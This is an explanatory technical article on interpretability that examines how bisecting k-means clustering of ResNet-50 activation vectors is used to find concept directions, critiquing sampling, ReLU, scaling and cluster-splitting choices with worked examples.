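# Finding concepts in a vision network by bisecting clustering of its activations

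## Activations, concepts and why one would cluster them

Bisecting clustering of activations is an interpretability method for finding out what an image classifier has learned to detect. At each layer, a classifier turns every region of a picture into a long list of numbers. The method collects tens of thousands of these lists from one layer, groups similar ones, and takes the average of each group as a candidate concept, such as "bird chest" or "dog leg". *Decompose the Model* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2024) proposed the method for ResNet-50, a widely used network. *From Local to Global to Mechanistic* (Kim, Han and Kwak, 2026) extended the work and compared the method with two alternatives.

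### From a picture to a grid of vectors

He, Zhang and colleagues at Microsoft Research introduced ResNet-50 in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2016) and trained it on ImageNet. ImageNet contains photographs in 1,000 classes, such as "junco" and "foxhound", with 1.28 million for training and 50,000 for validation.

The network is convolutional, meaning that it slides a small filter across the picture and computes a weighted sum at each position. Each filter produces a grid of numbers, called a channel, with high values where the local pattern matches the filter's weights. A layer has hundreds of filters and therefore hundreds of channels, which all share the same grid of positions. The next layer's filters slide over this stack of channels instead of the picture.

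ResNet-50 takes a 224×224-pixel image as input. An opening convolution and a pooling step shrink the grid to 56×56, and sixteen blocks follow in four stages. Each block runs three convolutions, adds the result to the block's input, and passes the sum through a ReLU, a function that replaces every negative number with zero. Each later stage halves the grid's height and width and doubles the number of channels.

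| Stage | Blocks | Grid | Positions per image | Channels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer1 | 3 | 56×56 | 3,136 | 256 |
| Layer2 | 4 | 28×28 | 784 | 512 |
| Layer3 | 6 | 14×14 | 196 | 1,024 |
| Layer4 | 3 | 7×7 | 49 | 2,048 |

The stage names come from PyTorch's *Source code for torchvision.models.resnet*, which defines the version of the network that most people download. Block numbers start at zero, so Layer3.2 is the third of the six blocks in the third stage. After Layer4, the network averages the 49 positions into a vector of 2,048 numbers, and a last layer turns that vector into one score per class.

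Layers further down the table have less detail about where things are and more numbers to describe what is at each position. Neighbouring positions are four pixels apart in the image in Layer1 and 32 pixels apart in Layer4. The region that can influence a position is much larger than this spacing. In deep layers it may cover the whole image, although most of the influence comes from a smaller area.

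A pointwise feature vector, or PFV, is the list of all the channel values at one position in one layer. If layer $l$ has $C$ channels on a grid of $H \times W$ positions, its output for one image is a table with $HW$ rows and $C$ columns, and the PFV at position $p$ is row $p$, a vector $x_p \in \mathbb{R}^C$. A single photograph therefore gives 196 PFVs of length 1,024 at any block of Layer3. All the numbers in a PFV depend on the same region of the input, so it makes sense to ask what that region shows.

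Han, Kim and Kwak (2024) coined the term in *Respect the Model*, where they read the values just before a ReLU instead of after it. The ReLU sets every negative value to zero, so its output no longer shows whether a channel was slightly or strongly negative. To test whether the switched-off channels matter, they ran images through several networks, recorded which units were on and which were off, and then fed in an empty image while imposing the recorded pattern. ResNet-50 still ranked the right class first for 56.9% of ImageNet's validation images, compared with 74.4% in normal use. Some information was bound to survive because the pattern came from the real photograph, but the amount that survived is a fair argument for keeping the negative values, as the 2024 clustering work does.

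### Why single neurons make poor units

Some channels in a layer respond to one recognisable thing and can be interpreted individually, but many cannot. (Researchers often call a channel a neuron, though strictly a neuron is a channel's value at one position.) AISafety.info's *What are polysemantic neurons* gives the standard example of a neuron that activates for cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Cats and cars share no known underlying feature that would explain this. Such neurons are called polysemantic, and *Toward Transparent AI* (2022), a survey of work on the insides of networks, lists them as a hazard because any interpretation of one is more likely to be wrong or incomplete.

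The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has neurons, so it has to spread each feature over several neurons and use each neuron for several features. On this view, one should look for a direction, meaning a particular mixture of channels. Suppose, in an invented case with two channels, that car fronts produce the vector (3, 4) and cat faces produce (3, −4). The first channel is 3 in both cases, so it doesn't separate them. The direction (0.6, 0.8) does, since multiplying it with each vector entry by entry and adding the results gives 5 for the car and −1.4 for the cat.

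*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) lists the observations behind this picture. One is the famous but contested finding that in some language systems the vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", gives the vector for "queen". The evidence for vision networks is more direct. In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) built an automatic score of how interpretable a unit is, checked it against a large database of human judgments, and found directions in convolutional networks that were more intuitively meaningful than single neurons. *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors* (2023) breaks polysemantic neurons up into directions that each respond to one thing. *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) still uses channels as its units, and presents a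 way to rewrite a network so that one polysemantic channel becomes several, each active for a single concept.

Using directions instead of neurons reduces polysemanticity but does not remove it. A space with 1,024 dimensions has room for only 1,024 directions at right angles to one another. If the network represents more features than that, some of their directions must overlap, and measuring one feature will also pick up a little of others. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) concludes that some feature directions will then be polysemantic too.

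Kim and colleagues in Seoul wrote in 2024 that a PFV, unlike a neuron, "ensures monosemanticity", meaning that it holds one coherent concept. This seems too strong. A position on the edge of a wing covers both feathers and sky, and a later step of their own method writes each PFV as a weighted sum of several concepts, which would be pointless if it only ever held one. Their 2026 paper bases the case for PFVs on the safer claim that a PFV preserves the layer's complete response at one position.

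### Recognisable and used

A concept vector is a direction in a layer's activation space proposed to represent something a person can recognise. In the clustering method, it is the centroid of a cluster, which is the mean of its PFVs. For instance, concept 3,320 at Layer3.5 is a list of 1,024 numbers that Kim and colleagues named "Bird chest".

Calling such a vector a concept makes two claims, which need different evidence. The first is that the direction is recognisable, meaning that people shown the image regions whose PFVs lie closest to it will see what those regions have in common. The second is that the network uses the direction, so that strengthening or removing it would change the output in a way that fits the concept. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, includes the second claim in its account of features, stating that if a feature corresponds to a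 concept, raising or suppressing it should affect the behaviour that goes with that concept.

A direction that people can recognise may not affect the network's output. One for blue sky, for example, might make no difference to whether the answer is "junco" or "house finch". *Toward Transparent AI* describes "frivolous" neurons, which engineers can delete or merge away because they are not important to the network. The answer might also depend on a direction for which nobody has a word. Clustering by itself cannot settle whether a direction matters to the output, because the algorithm uses only the distances between vectors, not what the network does with them afterwards. Kim and colleagues (2026) accept a limit of this sort. They describe their framework as a proxy for understanding the computation and expressly do not claim "formal causal identification".

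### Three ways to get candidate directions

Kim and colleagues tried three procedures on the same kind of data.

K-means sorts vectors into a number of groups, $k$, that the user fixes in advance. It starts from $k$ provisional centres, puts every vector in the group of its nearest centre, moves each centre to the mean of its group, and repeats until the groups stop changing. The quantity it drives down is the within-cluster sum of squares,

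$$\sum_{j=1}^{k} \sum_{x \in S_j} \lVert x - \mu_j \rVert^2 ,$$

where $S_j$ is a group and $\mu_j$ its centroid. No round can make this sum larger, but the procedure may come to rest on a grouping that is not the best one, and a different start may lead to a different result. Every vector ends up in exactly one group. The bisecting variant runs the same routine with $k = 2$ again and again, splitting one existing group each time.

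Dictionary learning approximates each activation as a weighted sum of a few vectors from a learned set, the dictionary, rather than assigning it to a single group. The PFV from a spaniel's head might be 0.8 of "floppy ear" plus 0.5 of "brown fur" plus a small remainder. The fit minimises the squared remainder together with a penalty on the total size of the weights, which pushes most weights to exactly zero. The usual procedure alternates between solving for the weights with the dictionary fixed and improving the dictionary with the weights fixed. This is slow because it involves solving a separate small optimisation problem for each activation. In 2026 the Seoul group skipped dictionary learning for the two Layer4 blocks in their comparison because of the computation required.

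A sparse autoencoder (SAE) pursues the same goal with a small neural network. Leaving out some constant terms, an encoder turns the activation $h$ into a much longer list $z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e h)$, and a decoder rebuilds the activation as $\hat{h} = W_d z$. Each column of $W_d$ is a candidate concept vector, and the matching entry of $z$ gives the amount of it present. Training adjusts both matrices to make

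$$\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

small, where the second term is the sum of the sizes of the entries of $z$ and the number $\lambda$ sets how heavily it counts. After training, the encoder delivers the weights for a new activation in a single pass, with no optimisation per vector. Researchers on language models made the technique popular, and it has since become a standard tool in vision as well.

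Clustering has the advantage that each centroid is an average of activations that really occurred. Anyone who doubts a concept can look at the image regions whose PFVs are nearest to its centroid, whereas an SAE can learn a vector that resembles no activation at all. Kim and colleagues give this as a reason for preferring centroids when they trace concepts from layer to layer. However, k-means assigns each PFV to a single cluster. If image regions usually mix several things, this loses information, and dictionary learning and SAEs seem more natural choices. Kim and colleagues recover much of that information by using the clusters only to obtain the vectors, then writing each PFV as a sum of several of them. The clustering therefore affects which directions are available, but it does not limit each region to a single meaning.

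### What the method was for

Steinbach, Karypis and Kumar described bisecting k-means in 2000 as a way to group documents. Yearim Kim, Sangyu Han, Sangbum Han and Nojun Kwak of Seoul National University applied it to network activations in a September 2024 preprint, and an extended paper followed in May 2026.

The Seoul group objected that existing work on vision networks handled one class at a time. A researcher would extract concepts from the pictures of one class, then start again with the next, and end up with a separate list for each. There was no good way to tell whether the round head listed for "junco" and the one listed for "house finch" were the same thing inside the network. The group wanted one set of concepts per layer for the whole dataset, so that a concept could belong to many classes. In their diagrams, the two birds share concepts, including a "round head".

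The authors wanted to use these shared sets to build a map of the whole network that shows which concepts in one layer contribute to which concepts in a later one, and so on up to the class. In one example, "red" in a lower layer contributes to "bird chest" higher up and matters a good deal for "house finch", although red covers little of the picture. Each layer has its own set, with eight concept vectors for every channel, which makes 2,048 in Layer1 and 16,384 in Layer4. The authors call such a set a basis, but it isn't one in the strict mathematical sense because it has far more vectors than the space has dimensions, so the same PFV can be written as a sum of concepts in many different ways.

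For a given layer, the work runs as follows:

1. Sample: take one PFV from each of the 50,000 validation images, favouring positions that contributed to the network's output.
2. Split: divide the sample in two, and keep dividing until the planned number of clusters exists; the centroids are the concept vectors.
3. Label: look at the image regions behind the PFVs nearest to a centroid and name what they share.
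4. Decompose: write PFVs as weighted sums of a few concept vectors.
5. Test: remove or add concepts in order of importance and record how the output changes.

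## Choosing which activation vectors to cluster

Clustering can find a concept only if some of the vectors it is given show that concept. One photograph gives 3,136 PFVs at each block of Layer1, and Kim and colleagues keep one of them. They do the same at every layer, so each layer has its own set of 50,000 vectors. They pair each vector with a map of the pixels that contributed to it.

### Drawing one position per image

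The method samples positions at random, with probability proportional to each position's contribution to the network's output. Kim and colleagues argue that uniform sampling would select mostly background vectors. Sky appears in images of many classes and would fill much of the set, while a bird's beak covers few positions and would rarely be sampled.

Suppose that 40 of the 49 positions in a Layer4 grid show sky and nine show a bird. A uniform draw picks a sky position 82% of the time. If each bird position contributes ten times as much to the output as each sky position, weighting the draw by contribution reduces this to 31%, so the sample still includes background, but less of it.

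The group does not print a formula for these weights. However, Kim and colleagues define the "relevance" of a PFV in 2026 as its contribution to the logit, which is the network's raw score for a class, and this is presumably the quantity they used. The calculation comes from Han and colleagues and starts at the last block. Let $A_i^k$ be the value of channel $k$ at position $i$ there, and $w_k^c$ the weight that the final layer gives to channel $k$ for class $c$. For ResNet-50 their general formula reduces to

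$$\Phi_i^c = \frac{1}{49}\sum_k w_k^c A_i^k .$$

The 49 values of $\Phi_i^c$ add up to the logit for class $c$, apart from a constant, so each one really is that position's contribution. The relevance of the position is then

$$R_i^c = \max\Big(\Phi_i^c - \frac{1}{1000}\sum_{c'}\Phi_i^{c'},\ 0\Big).$$

Subtracting the average over all 1,000 classes lowers the weight of positions that raise every class about equally, as a patch of sky might. For earlier layers, Han and colleagues pass the relevance backwards by dividing each position's relevance among the positions that fed into it. The shares add up to one, but a share can be negative because an earlier position may reduce the result.

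A probability cannot be negative, so the group must have had a rule for negative relevance, but they do not report it. They also do not say whether they used the logit of the correct class or of the class the network predicted. The two classes differ for about a quarter of the validation images, based on the 74.4% accuracy that Han and colleagues measured. For those images, using the predicted class would mean sampling evidence for the wrong class.

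The fraction of vectors that survives the draw depends heavily on the stage:

| Stage | PFVs in 50,000 images | Share kept |
|---|---|---|
| Layer1 | 156.8 million | 0.03% |
| Layer2 | 39.2 million | 0.13% |
| Layer3 | 9.8 million | 0.51% |
| Layer4 | 2.45 million | 2.04% |

Taking one vector per image ensures that all 50,000 come from different photographs. A denser sample would contain many near-duplicates, because neighbouring positions cover overlapping regions and often have similar PFVs. Using only one vector probably misses the most variety in Layer1, where a PFV covers only a small patch and a photograph contains many unlike patches. In Layer4, each position already draws on a large part of the photograph.

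ImageNet has 50 validation images per class, so each class supplies 50 vectors per layer. A feature such as "dog leg" has plenty of data, since the hundred-odd dog breeds in ImageNet together supply more than 5,000 vectors. But 50 vectors is very few for a feature that only one class has, particularly in Layer4, where the group uses 16,384 clusters, or about three vectors per cluster. By comparison, in a separate 2026 experiment on a transformer, the group trained each sparse autoencoder on 500 million image patches.

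### What the sample leaves out

Earlier work gives some support to the concern about background. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Unsupervised learning of object semantic parts from internal states of CNNs*, clustered activations of VGG-16, an older classifier, at positions drawn at random without weighting. Although they had first cropped each picture to the object, some aeroplane clusters were sky, and some train clusters were railway track or trees.

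A network can learn to use the background, though. In *Neural Activation Patterns (NAPs)*, Bäuerle, Jönsson and Ropinski (2022) grouped whole images by their activations, and in a late layer of a ResNet-50 variant they found a group of images showing people holding fish. Nearly all of ImageNet's training pictures of the tench, a freshwater fish, show somebody holding one, so the network may rely on the person as well as the fish. Relevance weighting should still capture such a cue, because if the hands raise the score for "tench", positions on them have a good chance of being selected.

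Cues that matter in only a few images are more likely to be missed. Suppose a cue occurs in 20 of the 50,000 images and accounts for a tenth of the relevance in each. It contributes two vectors to the sample on average, and the chance that it contributes none is $0.9^{20}$, or about 12%. Two vectors among 50,000 are also unlikely to get their own cluster.

Evidence against a class is also less likely to be drawn, because the formula sets negative relevance to zero at the last block. In 2026 the group traced a picture of a tiger cat that the network misclassified as a boxer dog because of a boxer-like feature in the upper half. If the draw is based on the tiger cat score, a position that lowers this score gets no weight. Little is lost in this case, because pictures of actual boxers will supply boxer features. But other pictures would not make up for the loss of a pattern that only ever counts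 against classes.

The weighting also complicates the later tests of importance, because the group selects vectors for their contribution to the logit, clusters them, and then ranks the resulting concepts by their contribution to the logit. If most of the concepts turn out to matter, that is partly due to the selection. A finding that one concept matters more than another for "house finch" is still informative. The procedure isn't wholly circular, since the clustering algorithm receives the vectors without their relevance scores and the ranking covers every position in an image, including the background. But it would not be safe to claim that the layer as a whole consists mostly of directions relevant to the output. Clustering a uniform sample and running the same tests would show how much the weighting contributes, but the group reports no such comparison.

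Each of the 50,000 validation images also supplies a vector to the clustering, which leaves none unseen for testing. The group's tests of how concepts in one layer affect those in the next use 20 validation images in 2024 and 100 in 2026, all of which had already helped to form the concepts. In a Layer4 cluster of three vectors, one may come from the test image itself. Clustering vectors from ImageNet's much larger training set instead would have avoided this overlap.

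### Values from before the ReLU

Taking each PFV from just before the ReLU that ends a block preserves its negative entries and so changes which vectors count as similar. Suppose a block had two channels. The PFVs (3, −0.1) and (3, −6) would be 5.9 apart before the ReLU, but both would be (3, 0) after it, and clustering could not separate them.

The best reason for this choice is that a PFV before the ReLU is a plain sum of contributions from positions in the previous layer, so Han and colleagues can work out each position's share. After the ReLU, a channel that was set to zero no longer shows which contributions made it negative.

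Their experiment with on/off patterns gives weaker support, since these patterns can also be recovered after the ReLU, when only inactive channels are zero. The result is a reason to pay attention to inactive channels, but it does not establish that the distance below zero matters.

Clustering activations from before the ReLU also has a drawback. The next block receives only the values after the ReLU, so (3, −0.1) and (3, −6) both reach it as (3, 0). K-means may still put them in different clusters, which would then count as two concepts even though the rest of the network receives the same input. The group does not compare clusters made before and after the ReLU, so it is unknown how often this happens in ResNet-50.

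### Length and origin

K-means uses straight-line distance, so the result depends on whether the vectors are rescaled first. Kim and colleagues do not report any scaling or centring in either paper, and neither paper links to code that would show whether they did any.

The vectors $a = (5, 12)$ and $b = (10, 24)$ point in the same direction, but $b$ is twice as long, as might happen if the same pattern appeared once faintly and once strongly. A third vector, $c = (12, 5)$, has the same length as $a$ but points about 45 degrees away from it. The distance from $a$ to $b$ is 13, while the distance from $a$ to $c$ is 9.9, so k-means is more likely to group $a$ with $c$. Dividing each vector by its length before clustering makes $a$ and $b$ identical and puts $c$ at a distance of 0.76 from both. For vectors of length 1, the squared distance is $2 - 2\cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between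 them, so distance depends only on direction.

Scaling the vectors matters because the group treats a concept as a direction. Without scaling, weak and strong examples of one pattern can form separate clusters whose centroids point almost the same way, producing duplicate concepts. Scaling also affects the labelling, because in 2024 the group used cosine similarity, which ignores length, to find examples that illustrate each centroid. If they clustered by unscaled distance, some of the best examples for a concept may belong to a different cluster.

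Wang and colleagues tested the effect of vector length directly. They used their clusters to detect parts of cars, such as wheels and headlights, and scored the detections by average precision, where 1 is perfect. The clusters reached 0.48 with vectors scaled to length 1, and they call this scaling crucial. For single channels, scaling made almost no difference (0.37 with it and 0.38 without). They suggest that a vector's direction carries the visual information and its length does not. Their vectors came from VGG-16's pooling layers, which contain no negative values, so the result may not carry over fully to ResNet-50 before the ReLU. It is still the closest evidence available, so the missing detail matters to anyone who wants to repeat the work.

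Centring subtracts the average vector from every vector. This moves all the points by the same amount and leaves the distances between them unchanged, so k-means finds the same groups. But it changes the directions of the centroids. If the average is (10, 10) and two centroids are (11, 10) and (10, 11), their cosine similarity is 0.995, so they point in almost the same direction. After centring they become (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are at right angles.

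A third option is to rescale each channel. A channel that ranges from 0 to 10 can add up to 100 to a squared distance, while one that ranges from 0 to 1 can add at most 1, even though the next layer's weights may make the second just as important. Bäuerle and colleagues therefore divide each channel by its largest absolute value in the data. They don't shift the values, because they take zero to mean that a feature is absent. The drawback is that rescaling gives a channel that hardly ever responds, including its noise, as much weight as the others.

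### Positions, segments or whole images

Using single positions is itself a choice, and other groups have clustered larger units.

Bäuerle and colleagues use one vector per image. They reason that an animal's position in the picture doesn't change what it is, so they summarise each channel over the whole grid. The simplest summary is the mean, but different patterns of activation can have the same mean. On a 7×7 grid, a channel with the value 49 at one position and 0 elsewhere has a mean of 1, and so does a channel with the value 1 everywhere. Adding the standard deviation separates them, since it is 6.9 in the first case and 0 in the second. The maximum records the strongest response but not how much of the grid responded. In an early layer of Inception V3, another image classifier, clustering on the maximum put pictures with an artificial white background in the same group as pictures that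 merely had bright areas. Clustering on the mean and standard deviation together put most of the white backgrounds in a group of their own.

Whole-image vectors are good at showing which things occur together, such as a person and a fish. They cannot show which region produced the response, and an image of a bird on grass gives a vector that blends the two. Kim and colleagues' main objection to pooling is that it loses location.

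A compromise is to cut the picture into segments. For each segment, *Visual Concept Connectome* (2024) masks the rest of the image, passes the result through the network, and averages the activations over the grid. It then clusters these averages with k-means. Each vector corresponds to a clearly outlined region, which is easy to show to a person. But masking introduces blank areas and hard edges, so the network may respond to the segment differently than it would in the full photograph. The segmentation also limits what the clusters can represent, since a feature that spans two segments has no vector of its own.

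A PFV comes from the intact photograph and keeps its location there, but it can be too small a unit. Wang and colleagues had 176 clusters for cars and only 35 labelled parts. Several clusters usually covered different pieces of the same part, so a person reading them has to combine them to recover the whole part.

Keeping the PFVs from every position would remove the sampling problem. But Layer1 would need about 160 gigabytes at four bytes per number, compared with 51 megabytes for the group's sample, and sky and grass would take up many of the clusters. Drawing 20 positions uniformly from each image would need much less storage. It would give a million vectors, or about 8 gigabytes in Layer4, enough to check which concepts the weighted sample misses.

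## How the repeated splitting works

Once the Seoul group has sampled a layer's PFVs, it divides them with bisecting k-means into eight clusters per channel.

### The algorithm

Ordinary (flat) k-means moves all $K$ centres at once, while bisecting k-means works with only two at a time. Steps 1 to 5 below follow the textbook chapter *Cluster Analysis*, and step 6 describes how Kim and colleagues use the result.

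1. Put all the vectors in one cluster.
2. Pick a cluster to split.
3. Run k-means with $k = 2$ on the members of that cluster. Do this several times from different starting centres, and keep the pair of clusters with the lowest combined sum of squares.
4. Replace the cluster with the pair.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there are $K$ clusters.
6. Return the centroid of each cluster as a concept vector.

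Each split adds one cluster, so reaching $K$ clusters takes $K - 1$ splits, or 16,383 in Layer4. If a split divides a cluster into parts $A$ and $B$ with centroids $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$, their combined sum of squares is lower than that of the undivided cluster by exactly

$$\frac{n_A n_B}{n_A + n_B} \lVert \mu_A - \mu_B \rVert^2 ,$$

where $n_A$ and $n_B$ are the numbers of members. The expression is never negative, so a split cannot raise the total. It also favours even splits. In a cluster of 100 vectors, the fraction in front is 25 for a split into 50 and 50, but only 0.99 for a split into 1 and 99. Cutting off a single vector is therefore worthwhile only if it lies about five times as far from the rest as the two halves would lie from each other.

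The user decides how to pick the cluster in step 2 and how many trials to run in step 3. Kim and colleagues do not report either choice in their 2024 or 2026 work.

### Nine vectors, split by hand

Suppose a layer had two channels and the sample contained nine vectors:

- background: (1, 1), (1, 2), (2, 1), (2, 2) and (1.5, 1.5)
- beak: (8, 1) and (10, 1)
- eye: (8, 7) and (10, 9)

The algorithm receives the numbers without the labels. The nine vectors have a sum of squares of 202 around their mean. The best first split separates the five background vectors, with a sum of squares of 2, from the other four, with a sum of squares of 55, which reduces the total to 57. The centroid of the four is (9, 4.5), which lies between the beaks and the eyes and describes neither well.

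A single run of k-means may miss this split, depending on where the two centres start. A run that starts at (1, 1) and (8, 1) finds it. A run that starts at (8, 1) and (10, 9) stops with the two eyes in one cluster and the other seven vectors in the other, for a total of 88.7. Every vector is then closer to its own cluster's mean than to the other mean, so further rounds change nothing. Running several trials and keeping the one with the lowest total guards against such starts.

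Which cluster is split next depends on the rule for picking one. One common rule picks the cluster with the most members, which here is the background, with five members to the other cluster's four. Splitting the background lowers the total only from 57 to 56.2 and leaves the beaks and eyes together.

Another common rule is to split the cluster with the largest sum of squares. Here that is the mixed cluster, whose sum is 55, compared with 2 for the other cluster. K-means splits it into the beaks (sum 2) and the eyes (sum 4), which reduces the total from 57 to 8. The three centroids are now (1.5, 1.5), (9, 1) and (9, 8), one for each label.

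| Clusters | Total, splitting the cluster with most members | Total, splitting the largest sum of squares |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 202 | 202 |
| 2 | 57 | 57 |
| 3 | 56.2 | 8 |
| 4 | 7.2 | 4 |

With a fourth cluster, the size rule also separates the beaks from the eyes, because the cluster containing both is now the largest. But it has already used one of its four clusters to split the background into meaningless halves. With thousands of clusters, both rules will probably separate any large and distinct group eventually, so the choice of rule mainly affects how many clusters each region of the space receives.

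### Evidence on the two rules

Tests disagree about the rule for picking which cluster to split next. Steinbach, Karypis and Kumar, in *A Comparison of Document Clustering Techniques* (2000), found "little difference" between the possible rules and split the largest cluster. Kim and colleagues cite this paper for the algorithm, so they may also have split the largest cluster, though this is a guess.

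In *Choosing the cluster to split in bisecting divisive clustering algorithms*, Savaresi, Boley and colleagues found that the rule for choosing which cluster to split mattered. They clustered records of 16,000 galaxies, each with 32 measurements, and kept splitting until they had 256 clusters. Picking the cluster with the most members gave the worst results. Their main alternative was to pick the cluster with the largest scatter, meaning the average squared distance from the centroid. A cluster of a thousand tightly packed vectors can have a small scatter but a large sum of squares.

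Each clustering's score is the average, across its clusters, of a cluster's scatter divided by its distance from the nearest vector outside it, with larger clusters counting for more. The score measures how compact and separate the clusters are, but not whether they mean anything to an astronomer.

Savaresi and colleagues also point out that neither rule depends on a cluster's shape. In their example, one cluster has 2,000 points and a scatter of 0.53, and another has 1,000 points and a scatter of 0.10. The smaller cluster visibly consists of two separate groups, so it is the obvious one to split, but both rules select the larger one.

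The paper's own rule provisionally splits each candidate cluster, then projects its points onto a line in the direction of the split. It compares the spread within each half with how far the halves lie from the middle, and picks the cluster whose halves are most clearly separate. This rule gave the best scores on the galaxies, but the score measures much the same ratio of spread to separation as the rule does, so the test somewhat favoured it.

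Neither experiment is much like splitting a ResNet-50 layer into thousands of clusters. The galaxy result is still a good reason to report the rule, since someone repeating the work with a different rule could get a different set of concepts.

### Early splits are final

Once a split puts two vectors in different clusters, no later split can bring them back together. For example, suppose a layer with a single channel gives ten values: −10 four times, −1, 1, and 10 four times. Anyone sorting these into three groups would put −1 and 1 together in the middle.

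The best first cut for two clusters is at zero. It puts −1 with the four values of −10, and 1 with the four values of 10. Each cluster has a sum of squares of 64.8, so the total is 129.6. Cutting between −10 and −1 would keep −1 and 1 together but raise the total to 135.3. More trials would not have changed the first cut.

To get three clusters, the algorithm has to split one of these two. If it splits the left one, it separates −1 from the values of −10, and the total is now the right cluster's sum of 64.8. The best flat k-means result is {−10, −10, −10, −10}, {−1, 1} and {10, 10, 10, 10}, with a total of 2. A fourth cluster brings the bisecting total to zero but leaves −1 and 1 in separate clusters.

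In a real layer, an early split could likewise divide a group of similar PFVs. The method would then produce two or more nearly identical concept vectors for one feature.

The standard remedy, which *Cluster Analysis* recommends, is to use the final centroids as the starting centres for a run of flat k-means. Here the centroids are −10, −1 and 8.2. The value 1 is 2 away from −1 and 7.2 away from 8.2, so it moves to the cluster centred on −1 in the first round. The centroids become −10, 0 and 10, and the total falls from 64.8 to 2.

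The chapter calls this refinement necessary because each bisection finds a good division of only one cluster. The full set of clusters may not be even a local minimum of the total, so moving single vectors to a nearer centroid may still lower it. Kim and colleagues do not mention refinement in either description of their procedure. If they left it out, some PFVs will be closer to another cluster's centroid than to their own.

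### Cost and starting points

Given these drawbacks, the case for bisecting rests largely on speed and on the difficulty of starting flat k-means well.

In each round, flat k-means compares every vector with every centre. In Layer4, 50,000 vectors and 16,384 centres require 819 million distance calculations per round. The bisecting version compares a vector with only two centres at each split. If every split were even, a vector would go through 14 splits before reaching its final cluster, since $2^{14} = 16{,}384$. With one trial per split and one round per trial, the full clustering would take 1.4 million distance calculations, about 585 times fewer than one round of flat k-means. With ten trials per split, it would take about 58 times fewer.

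The saving depends on reasonably even splits. If each split removed only one vector, the remaining cluster would stay large, and the same count would rise to about 1.4 billion. Choosing the largest cluster to split does not prevent this, because that choice does not determine how evenly the cluster is divided.

With only 50,000 PFVs, however, flat k-means would also have been practical. Each distance in Layer4 involves 2,048 channels, so one round takes about 1.7 trillion multiplications. A modern graphics card can do several trillion per second, so a hundred rounds should take minutes. The amount of computation would be a serious obstacle with millions of PFVs.

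The stronger argument for repeated splitting concerns starting points. Flat k-means often begins with $K$ randomly chosen vectors as its centres. If the data contain ten equally large, well-separated groups, the chance that ten random starts fall one in each group is $10!/10^{10}$, or about 0.04%. With thousands of such groups and as many starts, about 37% of the groups would receive no starting centre, while others would receive two or more. *Cluster Analysis* explains that k-means often cannot correct this, because centres don't readily move between distant groups. K-means then splits some groups and merges others.

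Bisecting k-means needs only two starting centres per split, and running several trials takes little compute. It is still sensitive to the choice of starting centres, but much less than flat k-means is. There are also better ways to start flat k-means, such as choosing each new centre as the vector farthest from all the centres so far, though this tends to select outliers.

### The test on documents

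Steinbach and colleagues compared bisecting k-means with flat k-means and with three bottom-up methods, which start with every document in its own cluster and repeatedly merge the most similar pair. The documents came from eight collections of news stories, web pages and similar texts that people had already sorted into classes. Each document's vector recorded the words in it.

They evaluated the clusters using entropy and the F-measure. Entropy measures how mixed the classes are within each cluster and is zero if every cluster contains a single class. The F-measure scores the cluster that best matches each class, anywhere in the tree of splits or merges. The score falls if that cluster leaves out documents from the class or includes documents from other classes, and a perfect score is 1. The table gives the F-measure for bisecting k-means and for UPGMA, the best of the bottom-up methods,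 which merges the two clusters whose members are most similar on average.

| Collection | Documents | Classes | Bisecting k-means | UPGMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| re0 | 1,504 | 13 | 0.586 | 0.586 |
| re1 | 1,657 | 25 | 0.707 | 0.686 |
| wap | 1,560 | 20 | 0.675 | 0.643 |
| tr31 | 927 | 7 | 0.887 | 0.869 |
| tr45 | 690 | 10 | 0.808 | 0.853 |
| fbis | 2,463 | 17 | 0.681 | 0.672 |
| la1 | 3,204 | 6 | 0.786 | 0.696 |
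| la2 | 3,075 | 6 | 0.788 | 0.717 |

Bisecting k-means did clearly better on the two largest collections, slightly better on four others, equally well on re0 and worse on tr45. Steinbach and colleagues also report that it did better than flat k-means in most cases and only slightly worse in the rest. They give the figures for flat k-means in a longer technical report.

They explain that two documents on different subjects can share many words, so a document's nearest neighbour often belongs to another class. Bottom-up methods start by merging neighbours, so they make mistakes at once and cannot undo them. K-means is less affected by one misleading neighbour because it compares each document with a centroid, which averages over many documents. Bisecting k-means cannot undo its mistakes either, but its first decisions use the whole collection.

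This is decent evidence that the algorithm works well for sorting documents into a few broad classes, but much weaker evidence that it works well for PFVs. The collections had between 6 and 25 classes, usually with dozens or hundreds of documents in each, whereas a Layer4 cluster has about three vectors. Steinbach and colleagues also measured similarity by angle, and it is unknown whether Kim and colleagues scaled their vectors so that distance works the same way. Steinbach and colleagues note that bottom-up clustering does better in some other fields.

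### Does it suit uneven density?

In 2024, Kim and colleagues gave a different reason for choosing the method. They argued that background PFVs are numerous and close together, while those for an important feature such as a bird's beak may be spread thinly over a wider region. They considered bisecting k-means well suited to such data but did not explain which part of the algorithm handles the difference in density. It is most likely the picking rule, since the split itself is ordinary k-means.

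As an invented example, suppose the first split has separated 1,000 background vectors from 20 beak vectors. The average squared distance from the cluster's centroid is 1 for the background and 16 for the beaks. The algorithm then continues until it has 33 clusters. Assume that each split halves a cluster and leaves the average squared distance about the same. This is a fair approximation if the vectors vary in hundreds of directions, because a single cut mostly reduces the variation in one of them.

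| Rule for picking a cluster | Background clusters | Beak clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Most members | 32 | 1 |
| Largest sum of squares | 25 | 8 |
| Largest average squared distance | 13 | 20 |

If the group always split the cluster with the most members, its argument fails. That rule keeps splitting the background until the pieces have about 31 members each, and never splits the 20 beak vectors. A sparse feature would get clusters only in proportion to its number of vectors, however widely they were spread.

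The argument is stronger for the sum of squares. The sums start at 1,000 for the background and 320 for the beaks, so the beaks are split into eight clusters of two or three vectors, while a background cluster contains about 40. Splitting by average squared distance divides the sparse region even more finely, but too finely here, because every beak vector ends up in its own cluster. The centroid of a single vector is just a copy of it, so it doesn't show what several images have in common.

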